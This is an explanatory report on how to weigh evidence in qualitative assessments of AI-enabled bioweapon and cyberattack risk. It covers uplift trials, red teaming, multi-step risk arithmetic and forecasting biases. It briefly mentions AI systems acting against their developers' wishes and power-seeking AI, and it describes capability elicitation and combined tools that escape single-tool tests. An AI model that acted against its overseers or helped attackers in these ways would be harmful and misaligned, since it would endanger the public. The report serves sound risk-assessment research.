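# Evidence standards for qualitative threat assessments in AI risk policy

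## What is a qualitative threat assessment, and what can count as evidence for one?

A threat assessment is a judgment of who could cause what harm, by what means, and how likely that is. It is qualitative when it rests on reasoning, scenarios and expert opinion rather than measurements. Intelligence services, ministries and AI companies all assess how people might misuse artificial intelligence, most often for biological weapons and cyberattacks. They act on these assessments by funding laboratories, holding back models and writing rules. In October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, 2026). *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the MI5 head also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. Often nobody has yet measured whether the danger is real, or how large it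 is. What could count as evidence in the meantime depends on what the assessment claims.

### One sentence, several claims

Later that month the British government put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) justifies the lab partly on the grounds that increasingly capable AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a similar warning from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, about "new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens. Such warnings usually mean that an AI system could enable a novice to cause mass harm.

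That sentence makes at least five claims. An actor with little training must exist, and that person must intend to cause mass harm and prefer this route to a simpler one. The system must give them an ability they lacked, beyond what a search engine would have provided. They need the opportunity, which includes materials, equipment, money, and enough time before anyone stops them. A successful attempt must also cause many casualties. Any of these claims could be false even if the others were true. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, writes that open databases and design tools "could enable malicious actors" to enhance pathogens, but adds that laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment are still barriers, though weakening ones. That qualification concerns opportunity, and a reader who stops at "could enable" misses it. "Could" also does not specify a likelihood, since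 it fits an event that is barely conceivable as well as one that experts expect next year.

Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for all five. Hersman and Nelson (2026) describe how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed White House officials in 2023 and brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if properly assembled. He said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The chatbot's advice is evidence about ability and the test tubes are evidence about opportunity, but the demonstration shows almost nothing about novices, because Casagrande was a specialist who could tell good advice from bad.

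The usual remedy for this kind of slippage is a threat model, an explicit account of the actor, goal, steps and obstacles in one path to harm, which lets people dispute each step separately. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to what existing technology already makes possible. A system can provide uplift without adding marginal risk. For example, a chatbot might double the number of students who plan an experiment correctly but add no risk if none of them can get the materials. Researchers usually can't test the dangerous task itself, so they measure uplift on a proxy task, a safe substitute such as work with a harmless microbe. Validation means checking a claim against evidence that could have shown it to be false. Casagrande's briefing was not validation in this sense, since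 a chatbot that gave useless answers would presumably have led to no briefing.

### Why a benchmark score is not a risk

The most common numbers in this field are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to test their models. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about the know-how needed for laboratory work. A high score describes only the model, and risk depends on much more. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves".

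The arithmetic of a simple risk model makes the gap plain. In the scenario-based approach that Jackson and colleagues describe, an estimate of yearly harm has three components:

expected harm = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

AI could increase the risk by drawing in more attackers, letting each attack more often, raising the odds at particular steps or increasing the damage. A benchmark score can inform estimates of the odds at some steps, but only after someone has judged how the score translates into a person's chance of success. If a government starts screening orders for synthetic DNA, the risk changes even though the model's score doesn't.

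Scores can also misrepresent the ability they are meant to measure. They may be too high because the answers were in the model's training data or because the model exploited quirks in the questions, and too low because testers gave it too few attempts or too little computing time.

### The kinds of evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers one way to order the evidence about a given malicious use of a given AI system. The first stage is plausibility, which asks whether the system can be used this way even once. The second is performance, which covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task compared with other tools. The third is observed use, which asks whether people actually use the system this way. Before these comes Stage 0, in which someone has to think of the malicious use, so the framework reduces uncertainty only about uses that someone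 has already thought of.

Argument alone is most useful at Stage 0, where it can establish that a path to harm is coherent and show which step it depends on, but not that the path works. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a central claim of this type. It argues that general AI systems and specialised biological tools may together have capabilities that do not show when testers examine either one in isolation. If this combined-capability claim is right, even many reassuring tests of single tools would be weak evidence against it.

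Expert judgment adds knowledge that no document contains, and sometimes it is the only source for a quantity such as how many groups would try. Risk analysts have used it in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. But Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no prior data to calibrate on. When experts rely on the same benchmarks and incident reports as everyone else, their agreement is not independent evidence.

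Goldstein and Sastry list benchmarks under performance, while Jackson and colleagues find them most useful as indicators that a capability exists, which is closer to plausibility. Plausibility, the lower category, seems right for any benchmark that lacks a comparison with people using ordinary tools, because its scores cannot establish that the model adds anything.

In red teaming, people act as adversaries to expose weaknesses or dangerous uses. A successful attempt shows that a dangerous use is possible, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because a better prompt, an added tool or further training might have drawn out the capability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show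 that it is safe".

Uplift trials give the same task to people with and without AI access, so they measure directly how much the AI helps, which other methods leave to inference. The need for a comparison became obvious in 2023, after an exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, with instructions. The paper on the exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it included no comparison with a search engine. Follow-up studies that included one gave what Goldstein and Sastry call a "messier picture". A trial cannot establish that anyone would attempt an attack, and its participants are volunteers rather than attackers.

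A test of a whole chain runs the steps from start to finish, so it catches failures in the handover between steps, which tests of individual steps miss. Cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model or a person tries to break into, come close to this, and Jackson and colleagues consider them better than fixed questions. For milder harms, researchers can run field experiments. Kreps and Kriner sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators to see whether someone could fake constituents' views, and the legislators answered the AI-written ones only a few percent less often. Such a test cannot show how defenders would respond if they knew about the trick.

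Observed misuse is the only direct evidence about intent. It also corrects what analysts call mirroring, the assumption that an adversary will do what the analyst would do. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. A documented case shows that a type of misuse happens, and details of who did it, how, and how often can change a threat model. Because attackers conceal themselves, a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no misuse is occurring, and the cases that are discovered may not be representative.

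The framework's three stages are not ranked by strength, and by its own account real assessment moves back and forth between them. It mainly covers people who use AI rather than AI agents that act with little supervision, a gap that matters more now than it did in 2024. Still, the order of the stages is useful for reading policy documents. "Could enable" is on its face a plausibility claim, which a single good demonstration can support, but the decisions based on it about money and access to models usually depend on performance and use.

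### Why measurement is scarce

The most obvious obstacle is that nobody can ethically run the real experiment. Goldstein and Sastry observe that to learn how a propaganda organisation would use a new system, researchers would have to give it the system. Researchers also cannot release a pathogen to see whether it works. They have to use proxy tasks instead, and argue how closely each one resembles the real thing.

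Historical data cannot fill the gap, because the catastrophes in question have not happened. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues find nothing comparable for catastrophic AI misuse. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, they find that the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. They also note that as attackers adopt AI for routine work, data on what attackers achieve without it will become harder to find. Measuring uplift requires that data, because uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what they achieve without it.

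Secrecy is another problem, though some of it is justified. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, research on how AI affects biological and chemical risk is either limited or could itself create harm. A full account of a biological evaluation might teach a reader how to cause harm. But a developer that withholds its method also prevents outsiders from checking the result, and the confidentiality agreements that outside testers often sign may discourage them from speaking publicly.

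Studies are also slow. In March 2026, Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities reported a trial that gave novices access to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 the month before. Readers have to extrapolate from the results of such a trial to the models in use by the time it is published.

According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of the same name, major developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker finding than evidence of it, and the two are easy to confuse in a headline. Whether policymakers should require proof of marginal risk before acting is a separate dispute.

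### Which actor?

Whether a given test is relevant depends on which threat actor the assessment concerns, and the documents often describe that actor vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", G42 to someone with "only introductory biology experience", and OpenAI to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". All three could be called novices, but their backgrounds differ, so a trial that recruits one kind may provide little evidence about another. Magic is unusually specific, describing its cyber attacker as a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor in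 either the cyber or the mass-casualty weapons domain.

Zhang proposes that developers describe actors by six attributes, each graded in tiers, and works through two examples. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who acts alone and has access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who attack computer systems for money.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate student | Criminal group |
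|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | Prompts through existing interfaces | Advances the state of the art | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
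| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Describing both the student and the criminals as "moderately capable" would hide the fact that assessing them requires different evidence. The student already knows the biology, so a benchmark of biological knowledge is of little use. The relevant trial tests whether the system helps with planning and logistics, and its participants have doctorates. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so tests of knowledge retrieval are relevant, spread over several sessions, as their work would be. For a true novice, a trial needs participants without training and a comparison with ordinary internet search. An organised group can divide the labour and recover from failures, so a test with one person in one sitting will tend to understate what the group could do. A state can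 hire experts, so evidence about novices hardly matters, and the comparison has to be with what a skilled team achieves unaided. Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" seeking weapons of mass destruction.

The same test result can imply different chances of success for different actors. Suppose a model completes a task in 2 percent of independent attempts. Someone who can make five attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. With a hundred attempts, the probability rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, provided the person can recognise a success. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which success on cyber tasks rose with the amount of text that testers allowed the model to generate, so tests that allow little text may understate what a well-funded attacker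 could do.

Zhang wants developers to fix the profile before they run a test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before they see the data. The idea is sound, but the tiers need work. Zhang puts the graduate student, who has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, in a tier for people who run their own models, and the criminals, who rent their infrastructure, in a tier for people who own it. Zhang checked the scheme against published criteria for a good taxonomy but did not ask separate assessors to classify the same actor, so it is unknown how consistently others would apply it.

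## When does an argument about combined capabilities hold?

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about general AI systems and biological tools follows a pattern that recurs across threat assessments: causing some harm takes several steps, AI helps with each, and so AI makes the harm much more likely. The conclusion is sometimes true. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a capability may be below the level of concern when assessed alone but not when assessed with another. Likewise, systems that testers judged safe individually may be able to do more when used together. But the conclusion follows only if several other conditions hold, and written assessments often leave them unstated.

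| Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The harm requires the listed steps and no others | A hard step that the list omits, or a listed step that attackers can skip |
| AI raises this actor's chance at each step above what existing tools allow | A comparison in which people with a search engine do as well |
| One actor can use all of the help, in sequence | Results from one step that are unusable in the next |
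| No step remains so hard that it holds down the total | A step that AI does not help with and that nearly everyone fails |
| The rise in the total is large enough to matter | A large multiple of a tiny chance, with few people likely to try |

Readers tend to accept that one actor can use all of the help AI provides, because each piece of evidence looks sound on its own. Suppose one trial finds that AI helps doctoral students plan experiments, and another finds that it helps novices with simple laboratory work. Combined, the results describe a person neither trial tested. Murray and colleagues see the same problem in expert judgment. When experts estimate narrow parts of an attack, each may imagine a different mechanism, so the combined figures may not describe any coherent scenario.

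The list of steps also needs scrutiny. Murray and colleagues try to leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, and steps whose failures are already counted under an earlier step. Including either kind would make an attack look harder than it is.

### Five unnamed steps

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker without AI has a 0.6 chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. If AI raises the chance at each step to 0.8, the chance of completing all five becomes 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which is 4.2 times as high. A reviewer who looks at the steps one at a time and dismisses each one-third improvement as minor will miss this combined effect.

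If one step stays at 0.05 with or without AI, the total is 0.0065 without AI and 0.020 with it. The total still triples, but it rises by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 25 in the earlier case. "AI triples the chance of success" would be accurate, although about 98 of every 100 attempts would still fail. Even if AI made the other four steps certain, the total could not exceed 0.05. Raising the hard step alone from 0.05 to 0.6 would have a much larger effect, multiplying the total by twelve.

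Whether an increase of 1.4 percentage points is small depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success. With a hundred attempts a year, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.65 to about 2. That increase would matter little for petty fraud but would be disastrous for attacks with mass casualties. An assessment should therefore give the starting success rate and the expected number of attempts as well as the multiple.

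The hard step in this example is a bottleneck, and people often cite bottlenecks as grounds for reassurance. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) examine such an argument about biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common limits across AI developers. The argument is that AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, so even very large gains there may hardly raise the overall chance of success while the physical and hands-on stages remain hard. They accept the argument for now but call it "a monitored, time-limited assumption" because automation is eroding the physical barriers. They also note that one of those physical stages has no test specific to it, so the reassurance rests partly on an assumption about structure that nobody has measured.

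A small doubt about a bottleneck can matter more than the estimate that assumes it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on low-probability, high-stakes risks, points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard conditional on its main argument being correct. In the five-step example, the bottleneck keeps the total with AI down to 0.020. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the analysts are wrong and the supposedly hard step is really at 0.8 like the others. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.020 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.05. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the bottleneck doesn't exist.

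### When steps depend on one another

The arithmetic above assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true of real attacks. Suppose 60 of 100 attackers would succeed at each of the five steps. If the same 60 succeed every time, 60 complete the attack. But the five steps also produce 200 failures, which could be spread so that every attacker fails at least once and nobody completes it. So when each step has a 0.6 chance of success, the chance of completing all five can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

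Probability theorists call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For n steps with chances p₁ to pₙ, they are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

With AI, if each step has a 0.8 chance of success, the chance of completing every step could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Even perfect measurements of each step, with and without AI, would therefore not establish that AI raised the overall chance. Such measurements give a narrow range for the overall chance only when every step is close to certain. At 0.95 per step, for example, it must lie between 0.75 and 0.95.

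The extremes are unlikely, but an ordinary cause such as skill can change the overall chance of success a lot. Suppose half the attackers are skilled, with a 0.9 chance at each step, and half are unskilled, with a 0.3 chance. The average at each step is 0.6, as before. But because the skilled attackers tend to get through every step, the overall chance is about 0.30, nearly four times what it would be if the steps were independent. Suppose AI then raises the unskilled attackers' chance at each step to 0.7 and does nothing for the skilled ones. The average at each step rises to 0.8, as before, but the overall chance rises only to 0.38.

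| How the steps relate | Total without AI | Total with AI | Multiple | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.078 | 0.33 | 4.2 | 25 |
| Independent, with one step stuck at 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.020 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Half the attackers skilled, half unskilled | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.3 | 8 |
| The same people succeed at every step | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 20 |

Except in the case with the stuck step, the averages at each step are the same in every row. In the mixed group, the unskilled attackers' chance of completing all five steps rises from 0.002 to 0.17, about seventyfold. Anyone assessing the threat from novices would need that figure, which the average for the whole group does not show.

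Multiplication remains valid if each figure is conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of success at a step for someone who has already succeeded at all the earlier ones. Such figures are hard to get. An experiment that starts every participant at the fourth step with perfect materials does not provide one, because a real attacker would start that step with whatever the third had produced. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives an example from the early stages of a cyberattack, when attackers gather information and prepare their tools. Attackers arguably cannot fail at these stages, but the quality of their preparation varies and affects their chances later. A pass-or-fail test of preparation would show no benefit from AI even if the benefit were large.

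Accounting for dependence also takes more work as a model grows. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten has 45. They report that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption "is rarely justified", since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. But an analyst who models each dependence has to estimate its strength, and the uncertainty in those extra estimates can cancel the benefit of modelling it. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue for models with few parameters.

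One case has both a product of step estimates and a result for the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the phases of an intrusion into a company network, seven of them between 0.5 and 0.9, and got 0.084. In tests on a simulated company network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, or 0.60. Anterola and colleagues treat the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

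Part of the gap may arise because the phase estimates were for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, whereas the simulation was about taking over a network and gave the model a fixed way in. Ten runs are also few, although the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.26, is still three times the product of the phase estimates. The seven phases would need an average chance of about 0.93 for their product to reach 0.60. An estimator who gives every phase a moderate-sounding 0.7 gets an overall chance of 0.08.

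### Other routes and repeated attempts

A chain with one route through each step describes only one way to cause the harm. If an attacker can complete a step by any of several independent routes, the chance of completing it is one minus the chance that every route fails. If the hard step in the example has three such routes, each with a 0.05 chance of success, the chance of completing it becomes 1 − 0.95³, or 0.14, and the total with AI rises from 0.020 to 0.058. Anterola and colleagues argue that two of the six stages in their biological model have substitutable routes, so treating each stage as if it had only one route understates the risk.

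Alternative routes do not always combine in this way. Murray and colleagues distinguish cases in which trying one route rules out the others, for instance because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. In those cases, having alternatives only lets the attacker choose the best route. The routes may also all fail because the attacker lacks a skill that each one requires.

An entire analysis can also omit routes. Participants at a workshop Jackson and colleagues held suggested that many current methods may yield only lower bounds on risk, because they model a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound is acceptable for comparing two defensive measures, but not for showing that a system is safe.

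Repeated attempts also raise the odds of success. In the earlier example, a hundred independent attempts turned a 2 percent chance into an 87 percent chance. But attempts are rarely independent, because when defenders catch one, they increase scrutiny and later attempts become harder. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify claims that their systems are safe, makes this point mainly about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and extends it to close calls in human misuse. The relevant probability is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one.

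Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of detection, and detection stops all further attempts. The chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.020 ÷ (0.020 + 0.20), or about 9 percent, however many attempts the attackers make. Without AI it would be about 3 percent. A claim that persistent attackers will eventually succeed therefore depends on what happens after their failures, which assessments seldom discuss.

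### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

People usually judge a scenario's likelihood by impression rather than by doing this arithmetic, and added detail can raise their estimate when it should lower it. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension, which it includes, but the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the combination.

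Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and traced many instances of it to causal links. In another experiment, 58 percent of students judged it more probable that a randomly chosen man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share making the error fell to 29 percent. In a third experiment, students ranked a murder as more likely when the description included a motive, although that description excluded murders committed for any other reason. Threat scenarios usually include both causal links between steps and a motive for the attacker. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but warned that relying on them to judge probabilities "can be highly misleading".

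Anchoring is another source of error. In a 1974 passage reproduced by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, Kahneman explains that people start from the chance of success at a single stage and adjust too little. For five steps at 0.6 each, they overestimate the overall chance of success, giving an answer too close to 0.6 when the correct figure is 0.078. Anchoring also leads them to underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternative routes will succeed.

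The two averages in the Istanbul result are inconsistent, but either group could have been wrong. The invasion story may have made a remote event feel likely, or the forecasters who saw only the outcome may have failed to think of ways it could happen. Support theory, which Tversky later developed with Derek Koehler, allows for both explanations. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so spelling out how something could happen tends to raise its judged probability. A scenario that reveals a route the reader had overlooked should raise the reader's estimate of the outcome, but the reader should never judge the scenario likelier than the outcome. No fixed discount for vividness will separate the justified increase from the error.

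Rephrasing the question may help. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases shrink or vanish when people think in frequencies. How far that holds is disputed, but the exercise takes little effort. An assessor can ask how many of a hundred such people would get through the first step, and how many of those would get through the next, instead of asking how likely an attack is.

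### Why long chains seem unlikely

Sceptics make the opposite mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

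One upset does not refute a 2 percent forecast, and Arbital concedes that a low early estimate may have been reasonable. The gap in late March is better evidence. A candidate who has passed four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the chances at the remaining hurdles should rise too. Forecasters find it hard to predict how much they would change their minds. Arbital adds that people prefer middling probabilities, so listing more stages can make almost anything look improbable, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list.

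Treating linked events as independent has done serious harm outside forecasting. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the case of Sally Clark, a British mother convicted in 1999 of murdering her two babies. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two unexplained infant deaths in such a family was about one in 73 million. That figure came from multiplying the chance of one death, roughly one in 8,500, by itself. But siblings share genes and a home, so a second death may be much more likely after a first. A court overturned Clark's conviction in 2003.

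Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's stages can be reasonable, because some outcomes do require many things to go right. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on Arbital, goes too far in calling this "a doomed methodology". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same reply in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies six conditional probabilities, from 40 to 95 percent, to get about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith acknowledges the biases that Arbital describes, but notes that squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it depends on. Because catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, the report treats its product as a lower bound and adds a percentage point or two. It also restates the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, to check whether the figures agree.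 Threat assessments could easily do the same.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pitfall in counting alternative routes that is the mirror image of Silver's. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each only a 5 percent chance has arrived at about a 40 percent chance of disaster. The author has some choice in how many routes to list, just as in how many stages.

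### Questions to put to the argument

- Who is the actor, and does every piece of evidence concern that kind of actor?
- Does the harm really require each listed step, and could an expert name one that is missing?
- What could the actor achieve at each step without the AI system?
- Which step is hardest, does AI help with it, and what would make it easier?
- Do the estimates for later steps assume the materials and results that this actor would really have by then?
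- What other routes are there, and do they fail for the same reasons?
- How many attempts could the actor make before someone intervened?
- Is the claimed rise a multiple or an absolute change, and from what starting figure?
- Has anyone run the whole chain from start to finish on a safe substitute?
- What result would lead the author to withdraw the claim?

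## What have uplift trials found, and what can they not show?

A threat model usually has to assume what an actor could achieve without AI, but an uplift trial measures it. The first large trials involved only desk work. In OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and others with GPT-4 as well. Graders scored the answers out of ten. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that both could plausibly have arisen by chance.

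GPT-4 is now obsolete, and a good written answer doesn't show that someone can carry out an experiment. By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a co-author of the trial that followed, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether untrained people could use that knowledge to get results in a laboratory. The few studies in wet laboratories, where people handle physical samples, were pilots with ten participants or fewer. In one of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done such work tried a standard exercise with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The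 results leaned towards the AI group, but there were too few participants to conclude much.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger test in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests.

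Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks used low-risk materials to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes and an exercise in measuring RNA. Staff taught safety and stated the goal of each task, but did not provide protocols or say which materials to use. Participants could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help.

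Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, which means they recorded the main outcome they would measure before it began. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. However, after the study ended but before unblinding the data, the researchers lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold to match what their own staff could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

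The table's success rates for single tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which is the nonprofit Active Site's own summary. The other figures come from the paper.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone | Ratio of the two rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
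| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's completion rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, so the AI group's rate was about a fifth lower. Only nine people finished in total, so a small change could have reversed the result. If one more person in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23.

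The confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 trials. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The paper's P value, 0.759, means that if AI made no difference, about 76 of 100 such trials would still turn out at least as well for AI as this one did.

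The trial is more informative about the absolute difference between the two rates, for which the interval runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group. The researchers had planned for a rise of more than 21 points, and the experts and forecasters surveyed in a companion study also expected a clear gain. The data fit an effect that large very poorly, but they cannot exclude a smaller one. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

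Cell culture gave the clearest sign that AI helped, with success rates of 68.8 percent with AI and 55.3 percent without it. The P value was 0.059, which means that if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear in about 6 in 100 trials. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5 in 100. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 percent against 62.5, and significant. This second result deserves only a little extra weight, because people do not drop out at random and cell culture was one of several tasks on which a difference could have appeared.

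Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis they had committed to. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval means what people often wrongly take a confidence interval to mean: if the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies inside it. The model gives an 85.5 percent chance that AI helps at all. (Both this interval and the one for the main outcome end at 2.62, which is a coincidence.)

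Hong and colleagues take the upper end as probably ruling out more than a 2.6-fold effect. That limit applies to one typical task and does not cap the danger of a long process, because gains on separate tasks can multiply. If three independent tasks were each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The model's direct estimate for the core sequence is much lower, at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

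The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and completion rates were higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people to progress. The results for the 22 steps are not independent, since anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Partial progress could still matter outside the study, where people can keep working past eight weeks.

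### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

A popular explanation for the weak result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, recall that some readers thought the trial confirmed this, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The disagreement matters for policy because better advice from a model would change little if novices lacked hands-on skill, but if bad advice was the obstacle, the result is reassuring only until the models improve.

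The original figures for cloning seemed to show that the main obstacle was manual skill. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them, a problem a computer can solve. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the paper coded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, a success rate at the bench of 21 percent. It looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the physical work.

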